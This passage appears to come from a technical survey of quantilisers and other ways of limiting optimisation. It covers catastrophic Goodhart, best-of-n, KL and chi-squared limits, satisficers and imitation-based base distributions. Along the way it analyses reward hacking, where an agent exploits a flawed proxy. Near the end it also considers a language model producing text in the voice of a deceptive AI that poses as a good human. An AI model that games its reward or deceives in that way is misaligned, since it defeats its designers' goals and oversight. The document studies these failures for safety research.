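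They assume that true value varies more than the error does. If the error varies more, the same formula can turn negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra unit of score lowers expected true value by a quarter of a unit. Light tails therefore don't protect against catastrophe when the errors are large and mostly raise the scores of bad plans.

In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case, the errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest where true value is lowest. True value averages 1 across all plans and can't fall below zero. As the threshold rises, the average among the selected plans falls towards that minimum. They find that it falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail. This is because a given threshold then keeps fewer plans. If the quantiliser keeps a fraction q of plans, their average true value is approximately q, whatever the shape of the tail. A quantiliser with q =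 0.01 would get about 0.01, compared with 1 for imitating the base distribution.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extends the heavy-tailed analysis to agents that are penalised for departing from a base model. A quantiliser's q determines its row in the table. Ranking plans more accurately brings the quantiliser closer to the figure in that row, and only a smaller q moves it down to the next row.

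### Optimising without limit

Two papers from 2026 study what happens when an agent optimises a flawed goal as hard as possible. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* defines an optimiser by a target, a starting distribution over states of the world, and a power k. At k = 0 the optimiser leaves the distribution unchanged. As k grows, the expected value of the target never falls, and in the limit all the probability moves to states that maximise the target. For example, a "Boltzmann optimiser" multiplies each state's probability by e^(k × value) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

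The paper calls an agent's value function η-catastrophic if, as k grows without limit, every optimiser from every starting distribution brings expected human value to η or below. If η is the lowest human value of any state, the function is simply called catastrophic. A function that leads to catastrophe under only some optimisers doesn't qualify.

The paper's first setting has finitely many states, with values between 0 and 1. Training guarantees that the agent and the humans disagree about at most a fraction β of the states. Theorem 4.1 assumes that humans consider no state perfect (worth exactly 1) and don't value all states equally. A catastrophic value function can then satisfy the training guarantee if and only if β is at least one divided by the number of states, which allows disagreement about a single state. If the agent gives the state humans like least a value of 1 and agrees with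 them about the rest, that state becomes its unique favourite.

The paper illustrates this with an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. The values that humans give the four possible settings are:

- 0.9 if both trains go straight;
- 0.7 if only the second train turns;
- 0.4 if only the first train turns;
- 0 if both turn, because they crash.

The agent agrees about the first three settings but gives the crash a value of 1. If all four settings are equally likely at the start, a Boltzmann optimiser causes a crash 25% of the time at k = 0, about 70% at k = 10 and more than 99% at k = 50. With 20 switches there are over a million settings, and training would have to get every one right to rule out such a function.

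Theorem 4.2 gives a little more reason for hope. If humans rate some states as perfect and assign at least three different values overall, a catastrophic function must be wrong about every perfect state as well as the bad one. With a million states, 10,000 of them perfect, the function would have to be wrong about at least 10,001. Training that kept disagreement below 1% would therefore exclude such a function.

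The problem fully returns when states vary continuously. Theorem 5.1 requires that the agent's values differ from human values by more than a tolerance α with probability less than β. However small α and β are, some catastrophic function satisfies this condition. It can match human values almost everywhere and have a very thin spike at the worst state. The paper describes this function as "not particularly natural".

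The theorems show only that such functions exist, and they concern the limit of unlimited power. A quantiliser with a fixed cutoff never approaches that limit, because it keeps spreading its choices over a fraction q of the base distribution, however well it ranks plans. To meet the paper's definition of an optimiser, its q would generally have to shrink towards zero as k grew.

At a fixed q, the training guarantee becomes useful again if the designers checked the agent's values on the base distribution. Badly misjudged plans then have a base probability of at most β, so a quantiliser picks one with probability at most β/q. Since values lie between 0 and 1, the expected human value falls short of the expected proxy value by at most α + β/q. With α = 0.05, β = 0.0001 and q = 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.06, and the badly misjudged plans that ruin a maximiser account for at most 0.01 of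 it. The paper recommends research on quantilisers but does not do this calculation.

Marklund and colleagues ask how much information a designer would have to supply to make a maximiser safe. They count performance as catastrophic if it falls below some threshold between two baselines. The higher baseline is the best performance possible for an agent that, like the robot that falls over, knows nothing about its environment or what the designer wants. The much lower one results from using full knowledge of the environment to pursue an unrelated goal.

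Their first theorem gives a lower bound on how many bits of information about the designer's true preferences the proxy must contain for a maximiser to stay above the threshold. The bound is the product of two factors: one that grows as the result of pursuing an unrelated goal gets closer to zero, and 1/a, where a is the greatest chance that any particular outcome has of being achievable, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The designer in effect needs to describe a long list of safe outcomes, because any one of them may be unachievable in the actual world.

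For example, with a safety threshold of 0.5 and a figure of 0.001 for unrelated goals, the first factor is about four bits. If any given outcome has a one in a billion chance of being achievable, the proxy needs at least four billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is a lot of information about human preferences, but perhaps not an impossible amount. Marklund and colleagues have millions or billions of terabytes in mind for their coding agent. A figure that large requires safe outcomes to be almost unimaginably rare among the outcomes that an arbitrary goal would produce.

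The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, and that values are unrelated to what the agent can achieve. But real preferences have patterns, so someone who dislikes one blackout probably dislikes most blackouts. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes and none between groups. This generalisation only slightly reduces the information the designer needs if all the outcomes in a group are achievable in exactly the same circumstances, as the paper supposes in its example. The designer needs far less if a group is much easier to reach than any one of its members.

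In this model, a more capable agent differs only in knowing more about the environment, which it uses to choose a policy. A given policy has the same effects whichever agent chooses it. So if uninformed policies are safe, a quantiliser that used them as its base distribution would keep the same p as it learned more, and its risk would still be at most p/q. But it might not be very useful. If nearly all random controllers make the robot fall over, so will nearly all of the best 1%.

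A third theorem, called Goldilocks' Law in the paper, is that limited optimisation can do better than this baseline. However few bits the designer can supply, there is some proxy and some positive amount of optimisation pressure that together beat the best uninformed policy. The only condition is a positive chance that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others in the actual environment. The theorem doesn't specify how much pressure is right, or whether an existing proxy is suitable.

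### Discarding the very top as well

If the worst plans are at the top of the ranking, an obvious remedy is to discard the top as well as the bottom. An agent could pick at random from plans between the 90th and 99th percentiles instead of from the whole top 10%. With standard normal scores and perfect ranking, this lowers the average score only slightly, from 1.75 to 1.65.

Discarding the top 1% of plans eliminates the risk in the example where the 100 catastrophic plans scored highest of all. A plan drawn from the whole top 10% has a one in 1,000 chance of being catastrophic, but there are no catastrophic plans between the 90th and 99th percentiles. Designers should discard the top 1% if they have good evidence that the danger lies there and will stay there.

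The worst-case theorem gives no reason to discard the top here, just as it gave none for the band between the 85th and 95th percentiles. Discarding the top leaves a band containing only 9% of the base distribution, which raises the ceiling on risk from p/0.1 to p/0.09 and lowers the average score.

The next table shows how much the risk of catastrophe depends on where the bad plan ranks by proxy score. Again there is one catastrophic plan in a million, and the true proxy scores of the rest are standard normal.

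| True proxy score of the catastrophic plan | Agent's ranking | Risk per million, top 10% | Risk per million, 90th to 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Perfect | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | Errors with a standard deviation of 3 | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| 2 | Perfect | 10 | 11 |

The upper cutoff fully protects against a plan that scores 4 only if the ranking reliably puts that plan at the top. The noisy ranking puts it in the band about 36% of the time and above the band only 13% of the time. A catastrophic plan that scores 2 belongs at about the 98th percentile, so even a perfect ranking puts it inside the band.

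Catastrophic plans can also move down the ranking without changing. Suppose the designers switch to a more capable source of plans, and 2% of the plans it proposes are harmless and score higher than the 100 catastrophic ones. The catastrophic plans are now just below the 98th percentile, and the agent picks one with probability 100 in 90,000, or about 0.11%. A band that tests had shown to be completely safe is now slightly riskier than the ordinary top 10%. A correction to the score could have the same effect if it lowered the catastrophic plans' scores enough to put them in the band but not enough to drop them below it.

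An upper cutoff gains little even when errors are heavy-tailed, where the argument for it seems better because the highest scores are mostly mistakes. In the heavy-tailed example, discarding the top 0.1% of plans from the top 1% raises the average true value only from about 1.2 to 1.3, because the discarded plans are just a tenth of the top 1%.

Someone who knew the exact distribution of the errors could do better by always choosing the plan with the highest expected true value, which is about 1.5 and occurs close to the 99th percentile. But this peak is sensitive to the shape of the tail, which is hard to know. An agent that always takes the plan at one fixed percentile also has no limit on its density ratio. If that plan is catastrophic, the agent chooses it every time.

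### Choosing q from the accuracy of the proxy

So far the designers have simply picked a cutoff. Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, tries to derive it from how accurate the proxy is known to be. His agent has a probability distribution over each policy's true value, on a scale from 0 to 1, rather than a single score. The designers also have a "generalisation bound", an upper limit on how badly these distributions fit the true values on average over the base distribution. They could get one by testing the proxy on examples it wasn't trained on.

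The derivation has four steps.

1. For each policy, measure the misfit as the negative logarithm of the probability density that the agent gives to the policy's true value. The misfit is large when the truth surprises the agent. The generalisation bound says that it averages at most B over the base distribution.
2. Add a constant C that is large enough to keep the misfit from ever being negative. The inequality behind the p/q bound then applies, so for any way of choosing policies whose density ratio is at most 1/q, the average of misfit plus C is at most (B + C)/q.
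3. Collect every possible assignment of true values to policies that satisfies this limit. The designers can't rule out any of these.
4. Choose the distribution over policies that has the highest expected value under the worst of these assignments.

Narrower selection loosens the limit in the second step, which allows worse assignments in the third. The agent therefore narrows its selection only as far as its knowledge of the proxy's accuracy justifies. The result is often a quantiliser, but sometimes the agent also cuts off the top of the ranking because the value estimates there are too uncertain. This gives a principled reason for an upper cutoff, though it depends on the agent knowing where its estimates are unreliable.

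Gillen notes that Taylor had already proved a similar result for a simpler kind of accuracy. If the proxy is wrong by at most k on average over the base distribution, the best choice is always a quantiliser, and its guarantee is its average score minus k/q, as in Carey's framework. The table extends the earlier example, with standard normal scores and perfect ranking, to more accurate proxies.

| Average error k | Best cutoff q | Guaranteed true value | Largest possible loss, k/q |
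|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.026 | 1.9 | 0.38 |
| 0.001 | 0.0033 | 2.7 | 0.30 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00039 | 3.4 | 0.26 |

A more accurate proxy justifies a much smaller q, and the agent gets better results without a larger possible loss. One commenter objected that the method only limits the damage from a flawed proxy, since policies the proxy overrates still have an advantage. Gillen agreed, but replied that the damage should stay constant as the proxy improves and optimisation increases. In this example, the damage falls slightly.

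A smaller q is safe only if k really is smaller. If designers believe k is 0.001 when it is actually 0.01, they will set q to 0.0033, and the largest possible loss will be about 3.0 instead of 0.30. The guaranteed true value then drops from 2.7 to roughly zero, which is no better than an average plan.

Proven bounds, by contrast, tend to be too high. Gillen cites an upper bound of about 16% on the error rate of a program that recognises handwritten digits, when its actual error rate is probably about 1.8%. An agent that relied on such a bound would be safe but much too cautious. In the table, overestimating k tenfold, as 0.01 instead of 0.001, reduces the guaranteed value from 2.7 to 1.9.

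The commenter who said that the method only limits the damage also worried that people would always be tempted to let the agent optimise a little more than the rule allows. Each increase does little extra damage, and people may notice only afterwards that they have reached a dangerous level. Gillen hoped that a q derived from theory would be less tempting to adjust than one picked by hand. But an operator who knows that the bound is ten times too loose has a good argument for adjusting q.

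A more technical critic pointed out that nearly every way of restraining an agent is optimal for some worst-case problem, so showing that a method is optimal for one proves little unless that problem matches the dangers designers face. Gillen agreed, and thought his contribution was to start from a quantity designers can measure, so that nobody has to guess how much hidden harm is tolerable.

That quantity is an average, however, so very different flaws can produce the same value. On a scale from 0 to 1, a proxy that overrates every plan by 0.001 has the same average error as one that scores 999 plans in 1,000 correctly but gives the other, a total disaster, a perfect 1. Even a maximiser could use the first proxy safely, but a quantiliser with a q of 0.0033 could choose a disaster about 30% of the time if it used the second.

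## Other ways to limit optimisation, compared at equal strength

If one in a million plans in the trusted distribution is catastrophic, a quantiliser with a cutoff of 0.01 has a risk of at most one in 10,000. Several other methods also keep an agent near a trusted distribution, or ask it for less than the best, and some are easier to build. To compare them fairly, we can set the quantity each method limits to its value for this quantiliser, then calculate the method's maximum risk. These maximum risks range from one in 10,000 to certainty.

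### Best-of-n

In best-of-n, the agent draws n plans from the base distribution and takes the one with the highest proxy score. Developers often use it with language models. The language model writes n answers, and a reward model, which predicts human ratings, picks the highest-scoring one.

The agent can choose a catastrophic plan only if at least one of its n draws is catastrophic. Each draw is catastrophic with probability p, so the risk is at most np. With n = 100 and p = 10^-6, this bound is one in 10,000, the same as for the quantiliser.

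The density ratio is at most n for a similar reason. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probabilities when no two plans have the same score. Let b be a plan's base probability, and F the total base probability of that plan and all plans that score lower. All n draws come from this group with probability F^n, and all n score lower than the plan with probability (F − b)^n. Best-of-n therefore chooses the plan with probability F^n − (F − b)^n, which is at most nb.

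The ceiling on risk is the same however the agent picks among its draws. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) study two variants of best-of-n in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. "Soft" best-of-n picks randomly among the draws, favouring higher scores, and its risk is also at most np. "Best-of-Poisson" makes the number of draws random, and its risk is at most p times the average number of draws.

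Below the ceiling, best-of-100 differs from the quantiliser because it has no sharp cutoff. Its density ratio is close to 100 at the very top of the ranking, 37 at the 99th percentile and 0.003 at the 90th. If the ranking is perfect, the quantiliser would never choose a catastrophic plan at percentile 98.5, but best-of-100 would choose it about 22 times in a million. With standard normal scores, best-of-100 also gets a lower average score than the quantiliser, 2.51 against 2.67. Taylor's optimality theorem implies this, since both agents have the same limit on their density ratio.

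Best-of-n and quantilisers differ more when computing power gets cheaper. In best-of-n, the number of draws also sets how narrowly the agent selects, so extra computing raises the ceiling on risk, and the gains are modest even in the best case. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which proposes a more pessimistic way of picking among the draws, includes a proof that with normally distributed true rewards, even an agent that could see those rewards would gain at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations on average. Going from 100 draws to 10,000 raises the average score of the best draw from 2.51 to 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, while the ceiling on risk rises from 0.01% to 1%. A quantiliser could use the same 10,000 draws to choose at random among the best 100, and its ceiling would stay at 0.01%.

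Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how this affects average performance. They measure a reward model's inaccuracy by ε², its mean squared error over the base distribution. Their upper bound on how far best-of-n falls short of a good comparison policy has two parts. One shrinks roughly as 1/n, because more draws are likelier to include a good answer. The other is proportional to √(nε²) and grows with n, because the agent gets better at finding answers that the reward model overrates. With rewards between 0 and 1, ε² = 0.0001 and a constant of 1, the second part is 0.1 at n = 100 and reaches 1, the full range of the rewards, at n = 10,000.

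This is an upper limit, but Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss grows this way. In one of their tests on school maths problems, using a weak reward model to pick the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers gave lower accuracy than taking a single answer.

A designer might hope to raise n until the results stop improving. Khalaf and colleagues call the point where true reward starts to fall the "hacking threshold", and offer a theorem that true reward has at most one turning point as n grows. As printed, the theorem covers any bounded true reward, which can't be right. Suppose plans have a true value of:

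- 1 in the bottom 90% of the proxy's ranking;
- 0 from there to the top thousandth;
- 1 from there to the top millionth;
- 0 in the top millionth.

The average true value is then about 0.9 at n = 1, 0.1 at n = 100, 0.9 at n = 100,000 and almost zero at n = 100 million. The theorem holds if true value rises and then falls along the ranking. But a designer who doesn't know the shape of the curve can't treat a long run of improving results as evidence that the next increase in n is safe.

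### Limits on KL divergence

Developers who train language models on human ratings usually limit KL divergence instead. KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of the density ratio over the agent's own choices, measured in nats. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train the language model to maximise a reward model's score minus a penalty proportional to the language model's KL divergence from its original version.

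Every plan that the quantiliser might choose has a density ratio of 100, so its KL divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. Another agent with the same KL divergence might take the catastrophic plan with probability a and otherwise copy the base distribution. Its KL divergence would be

a × ln(a/p) + (1 − a) × ln((1 − a)/(1 − p)).

With p at one in a million, this comes to 4.6 nats when a is about 0.38. The agent makes the catastrophic plan 380,000 times likelier than it was, but the KL divergence uses the logarithm of that ratio, which is only about 12.8, and weights it by the 38% probability that the agent takes the plan. So at the same KL divergence, the quantiliser's risk is at most 0.01% and this agent's is 38%.

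The actual risk from an agent that maximises its score depends on how the proxy scores catastrophic plans. Suppose again that the benign plans have standard normal scores, and that the agent gets the highest average score it can within a KL limit of 4.6 nats. In a similar illustrative calculation, it takes a catastrophic plan about 0.2% of the time if the plan scores 4, 16% if it scores 6 and 33% if it scores 10. The quantiliser takes the plan 0.01% of the time in all three cases. When there is no such plan, the KL-limited agent does somewhat better than the quantiliser, with an average score of about 3.0 against 2.67.

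A tighter cap of about 0.00036 nats would bring the worst case down to one in 10,000. If scores are normally distributed, an agent under that cap could raise its average score by only 0.03.

Which of two methods does better can depend on how optimisation strength is measured. Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n with "rewind-and-repeat", in which the agent keeps drawing until a plan's score reaches a threshold. Like other score thresholds, this amounts to quantilising. They find that best-of-n gives better results for the same KL divergence. Best-of-100 has a KL divergence of at most 3.6 nats and beats a random draw 99.0% of the time, while rewind-and-repeat at 3.6 nats does so 98.7% of the time. But if both methods have a density ratio of at most 100, rewind-and-repeat beats a random draw 99.5% of the time, with the same average number of draws as best-of-100. The second comparison is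 more relevant to someone worried about a rare catastrophe.

One of their examples gives a reason. A model has five possible outputs. The highest-scoring one has a base probability of one in 10,000, and the other four are equally likely. If the highest-scoring output were catastrophic, increasing n from 10 to 100 would raise the risk from 0.1% to 1%, but it would raise the KL divergence only from about 1.16 to 1.41 nats.

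### When the proxy score has a heavy tail

Kwa and colleagues prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL limit does not cap the average score if the score is heavy-tailed under the base distribution. For any target average score and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

The construction raises the probability of scoring above a very high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. The average score then rises by at least about c, because the agent scores above t about c/t of the time. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of how much likelier those scores have become. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases.

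For example, suppose scores exceed t with probability 1/t³, and c is 1. With t at 1,000, the agent raises the probability of such scores from one in a billion to one in 1,000. Its average score goes up by about 1.5, and its KL divergence is about 0.013 nats. With t at a million, its average score goes up by the same amount, but its KL divergence is only about 0.00003 nats. If scores were normally distributed, raising the probability of scores more than 1,000 standard deviations above the mean to one in 1,000 would require a KL divergence of about 500 nats.

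If the true value is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence has almost the same average true value as the base distribution. So "catastrophic" here means an enormous proxy score with no real improvement, as it did for selection by threshold. The construction is more worrying if the plans above t are catastrophic in the ordinary sense. In the first example, the agent raises their probability a millionfold, to one in 1,000. A quantiliser with a q of 0.01 would choose them at most one time in ten million.

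The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would both keep growing under an ordinary KL penalty, which could still produce real improvement. They are more pessimistic about a fixed KL cap, because the agent can then raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme, and stay under the cap by letting the quality of its other answers fall.

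They also show that if true value and error are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the average true value without limit. The two open reward models they tested seemed to have light tails. With one of them, a search for high-scoring text found a string so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats, and this would raise the average reward by only 0.026. But other researchers have measured losses from over-optimising reward models, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those cases were not independent of true value.

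Limiting the score would rule out the heavy tail, but optimisation could still make rare plans much more likely. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and β is the weight on the KL penalty, the best policy has a density ratio of at most e^(1/β). A weight of 0.22 keeps the ratio below 100, but at half that weight it can reach nearly 9,000. Clipping the score can also distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that would become indifferent to huge gains and losses.

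Replacing each score with its percentile in the base distribution works better. No plan can then score far above all the others, and the largest density ratio is about 1/β, so a weight β of 0.01 gives a ratio of about 100. Best-of-Poisson comes very close to this policy. Khalaf and colleagues calculate that, for the same average percentile, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats higher than this policy's.

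### Chi-squared divergence

The chi-squared divergence is the average of the density ratio itself, instead of its logarithm, over the agent's own choices, minus 1. For the quantiliser it is 99. If another agent with the same chi-squared divergence takes catastrophic plans with probability a, the density ratio over those plans averages at least a/p. The plans therefore contribute at least a × a/p to the overall average, which is 100. With p at one in a million, a can be at most 1%.

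| What the method limits | Highest risk if p is one in a million | Highest risk if p is one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio at most 100 (quantiliser or best-of-100) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Chi-squared divergence at most 99 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| KL divergence at most 4.6 nats | 38% | 18% |

Making the catastrophic plan a million times rarer only halves the risk that the KL limit allows. The risk that the chi-squared limit allows falls much more, though by less than a factor of a million.

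Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a different argument for chi-squared divergence. They assume that the proxy has a correlation r with the true reward under a base policy, and speak of reward hacking when optimising the proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy gets. Let G be the agent's gain in proxy reward over the base policy, in standard deviations, and χ² its chi-squared divergence. Its gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is then at least

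(G − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

For a quantiliser with perfect ranking and standard normal scores, at q = 0.1, G is 1.75 and χ² is 9, so the formula rules out reward hacking if the correlation r is at least 0.81. The minimum correlation rises to 0.96 at q = 0.01 and 0.994 at q = 0.001, so a stronger optimiser needs a much better proxy for the same assurance.

The guarantee concerns average true reward and doesn't ensure an improvement. It also depends on a correlation that rare disasters can lower without being detected. Suppose a proxy is perfect except that it overlooks the harm from one plan, which has a probability of one in a million and a loss of 1,000 standard deviations of ordinary reward. That plan alone doubles the variance of the true reward, so the correlation r is only about 0.71. A test on 10,000 random plans would miss that plan 99% of the time and show a perfect correlation.

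Laidlaw and colleagues tested their approach on traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, a language model and a small grid world. The divergence used in RLHF compares the probabilities of actions in each situation, whereas theirs compares how often the agent ends up in each situation and what it does there.

In insulin dosing, the base policy had a true reward of −72.6 (in thousands), and optimising the proxy freely lowered it to −599. A KL penalty on actions gave −73.4. A KL penalty on situations and actions together gave −48.9, and the chi-squared version gave −47.6. Most of the improvement therefore came from including situations in the penalty, and little came from switching to chi-squared. For the language model, chi-squared did slightly better than KL, at 16.94 against 16.81, but in the pandemic simulation a KL penalty did best. These results use the penalty weight that gave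 the highest true reward, which designers usually can't observe. They are also averages over ordinary failures, so they are weak evidence about the one-in-a-million case, where the two divergences differ most.

Huang and colleagues use a chi-squared penalty to fix best-of-n. Their algorithm sets a cutoff score and makes each plan's density ratio proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. With scores between 0 and 1 and a penalty weight of β, the ideal version of this policy has a density ratio of at most 1 + 1/β. A weight of 0.01 therefore limits the risk to 101p, almost the same as the quantiliser's ceiling. Halving the weight only doubles the ceiling. The number of draws can now be set separately from the strength of selection, and once the agent has enough draws, adding more never takes its average performance below the guaranteed level.

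### Accepting a plan that is good enough

A satisficer accepts any plan that clears its threshold. It has no base distribution, and its rule doesn't determine which acceptable plan it takes. *Mild optimization* illustrates this with an agent that may carry out any plan with at least a 0.95 probability of producing a pink car. A plan with a probability of 0.99999999 also qualifies, no matter how drastic it is.

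The risk from a satisficer, which accepts any plan that reaches a threshold, depends on how it searches. Suppose 10,000 of a million equally likely plans reach the threshold, and the highest-scoring one is catastrophic. If the agent tries plans in random order and stops at the first acceptable one, its risk is one in 10,000. If it improves a plan step by step until it can find nothing better, and only then checks the threshold, it may choose the catastrophic plan every time. As jobs get harder and acceptable plans get rarer, random search becomes slow and step-by-step improvement becomes more attractive.

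An agent has a reason to go to extremes if it is rewarded for the probability of success instead of for meeting a threshold on that probability, as with the guard around the pink car. *Mild optimization* gives a general condition for this. If for every plan there is a better one that uses a little more energy, the agent's ranking favours using all available energy.

Picking at random among the plans that score within 10% of the best one found avoids filling the slice with mediocre plans, but the implied q shrinks as the agent searches more widely. With standard normal scores, an agent that considers 10,000 plans behaves roughly like a quantiliser with a q of 0.00026. With the same 10% margin, q falls to about 0.000006 after a million plans and about 0.00000002 after a billion. If p is one in a million, the ceiling on risk is 0.4% after 10,000 plans and 17% after a million. After a billion,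 it is above 100% and no longer limits the risk.

The margin also depends on where the scale's zero point is. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the ranking, but among a million plans, the number within 10% of the best score rises from about six to several hundred. If the score is capped and many ordinary plans reach the cap, as in the paperclip example, a wider search can't raise the threshold.

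### Aiming for a target

Jobst Heitzig and collaborators proposed "aspiration-based" designs in 2023 and 2024. These give the agent a target range for its expected outcome, and the agent looks for a plan that falls inside it. If the range is a 95% to 97% chance of a pink car, plans with a 50% chance and a 99.999999% chance both fall outside it. The agent therefore has no reason to add guards, and the target doesn't rise when the agent finds a better plan.

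If the target is achievable and the agent predicts the consequences of its actions correctly, it can keep the expected outcome within the target range. A stronger optimiser does this more reliably. But this constrains only the average of the quantity the designers specified. An agent with a target of 100 paperclips could make exactly 100, or it could take a one in 10,000 chance of making a million and otherwise make none.

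A plan can also hit the target exactly and still be catastrophic, and a more capable agent will know more ways of hitting it. Without a base distribution there is no density ratio to limit, so the agent's risk could be as high as 100% unless the designers add separate safety criteria for choosing among the plans that meet the target. For example, the agent could draw plans at random from a base distribution until one lands in the target range. If 2% of draws do, the density ratio is 50 and the risk is at most 50p.

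## Base distributions learned from human behaviour

The upper bounds on catastrophe risk for quantilisers, best-of-n and KL-limited agents all depend on p, the probability that a plan drawn from the base distribution is catastrophic. Designers usually intend to use human behaviour as the base distribution, because people already attempt most of the jobs designers want done and very few attempts end in catastrophe. But an agent can't draw plans from human behaviour directly. It has to use records of what people did, or a model trained on them, and the model's p can be much higher than that of human behaviour.

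### Sources of human plans

Human behaviour also reflects values that nobody put in the score. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, a post about agents built by imitation, gives the example of workers who never knock over vases because they know that people dislike broken ones. An agent that imitates these workers will rarely knock over a vase, even if its score doesn't account for vases.

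The simplest source is a set of records of people attempting the task. Carey and a student volunteer played a game with a simulated hopping robot for about four hours and collected roughly 3,800 attempts. A quantiliser with a q of 0.01 could pick at random from the best 38. This method suits a game that people can replay thousands of times, but few important jobs can be repeated that often, and 3,800 attempts are too few to establish whether p is as low as one in a million.

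For new situations, designers need an imitator, a model that predicts what a person would do. If the records include scores, they can train the imitator to produce the behaviour that goes with a given score, then ask for a score at the 95th percentile of those in the records. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* describes this as a way to implement a quantiliser. The method requires people who can demonstrate the job safely, even if they do it badly. The paper says people can plausibly do this for tending a kitchen or running a company, but expresses less confidence about managing a smart power grid, which is close to the job of Marklund and colleagues' coding agent.

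In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn suggests using a language model trained on human text as the base distribution. His prompt casts the model as a good person who wants to accomplish a certain task, and introduces a description of how this person intends to do it. Each completion is one draw from the base distribution. Jermyn points out that the prompt also fits people who wrongly believe they are good.

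*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) explains why a better prompt can't fully solve this. It treats a language model as a predictor of text, and a prompt as evidence about the world that the text comes from. Designers can supply only evidence that could appear in the training data. They can put the words "New York Times" above an article, but many people outside the newspaper have typed those words too. A web address attached to the text would be better evidence, though someone could also fake that. Similarly, designers can condition on a claim to be good, but not on whether the claim is true.

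An imitator can also copy the form of human work without the skill. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* describes an AI that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not the way people do. If it learns to imitate how a person fills in the grid, most of its grids will be wrong. A quantiliser that draws from these grids will rarely solve the puzzle unless q is very small, even though both the person and the AI can solve it easily.

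How to train a quantiliser at all is still an open problem, according to a commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation.

### When the imitator is nearly certain

A very good imitator may leave the quantiliser almost nothing to select from. Suppose the imitator models the person and the situation so accurately that it gives one action a probability of 99.9%. At q = 0.01, the quantiliser takes that action at least 90% of the time, even if it ranks every alternative higher. The alternatives have a combined base probability of 0.001, which the quantiliser can multiply by at most 100, to 10%.

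The agent avoids the predicted action altogether only if q is 0.001 or less. It then chooses only among actions to which the imitator assigns a very low probability. The person might have taken some of these actions, but others have a non-zero probability only because the imitator is imperfect. Lowering q therefore makes the agent's behaviour depend more on the imitator's errors and less on human habits.

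Designers could get more variety by predicting what the person would do in slightly different circumstances. People often pass over a plan because it never occurred to them, not because they thought it was bad. The designers might vary the order in which the person sees the options, the temperature of the room, or a random word the person has just thought of, and pool the predicted actions. This seems fine for most decisions, but it can make some worse, such as whether to wear a jacket, which should depend on the real temperature.

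### How p grows while q stays fixed

Suppose the designers keep q at 0.01 but replace their source of plans twice, each time with a more capable one. The first source produces one catastrophic plan per million, the second 100, and the third 10,000.

| Catastrophic plans per million | Highest risk at q = 0.01 | Smallest q that limits the risk to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.001 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.1 |
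| 10,000 | 100% | None |

With the last source, even an agent that picks a plan at random has a 1% risk, so no cutoff can bring the risk down to 0.1%. With the middle one, the designers can hold the risk at 0.1% by raising q to 0.1, but they lose much of the benefit of selection. If scores are normally distributed, a perfect ranker's average falls from about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean at q = 0.001 to about 1.75 at q = 0.1. The new source would have to produce plans that are about 1.6 standard deviations better on average to make up for the wider cutoff.

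If ordinary plans aren't good enough, the designers can change the prompt to describe a good and extremely capable person, which is the most obvious way to raise p. Jermyn imagines that the model then writes as a biologist who invents a very beneficial technology that also happens to make engineered pandemics easier. This danger still counts towards p, although he notes that it isn't special to AI, since it comes with giving anyone more capabilities.

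The prompt can also produce characters that aren't human. As the agent draws more samples and keeps only the best, Jermyn expects it to find biologists more capable than any alive today, or an existing biologist on the best day of their life. It may also find a deceptive AI pretending to be an extremely capable and good human biologist.

For example, suppose one text in a million from the unprompted model is in the voice of such an AI, and the rest are in human voices. The designers ask for work so good that only one human text in 10,000 would qualify, but all of the AI's would. About 1% of the qualifying texts then come from the deceptive AI. If these are all catastrophic and score well, a quantiliser with a q of 0.01 will choose one almost every time.

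In this example, the prompt in effect lowers q. It keeps only about one in 10,000 of the model's texts, and the quantiliser then keeps 1% of those. Together they select about as narrowly as a quantiliser with a q of one in a million applied to the unprompted model. Designers who considered only the quantiliser's q of 0.01 would miss the prompt's effect, unless they measured p again after changing the prompt.

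Hubinger and colleagues also worry that a model will predict the output of malign AI systems without its users knowing. They think this matters even if the model isn't superhuman, because neither a person nor a human-level AI should be trusted while doing their best to act as a malign superintelligence would. They propose careful conditioning, which means choosing prompts that make the model predict humans. They consider this the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models. This is more hopeful than Jermyn's view of prompting for capable people, although he is a co-author.

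#### Retraining on selected outputs

An imitator of people can't do much better than the best of them. Developers can get past this limit by letting the imitator attempt tasks, adding its attempts to the training data, and training it again. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* favours a version that always aims for the same percentile of past scores. The target still rises as the scores improve, and the base distribution is no longer human because it includes the imitator's own attempts.

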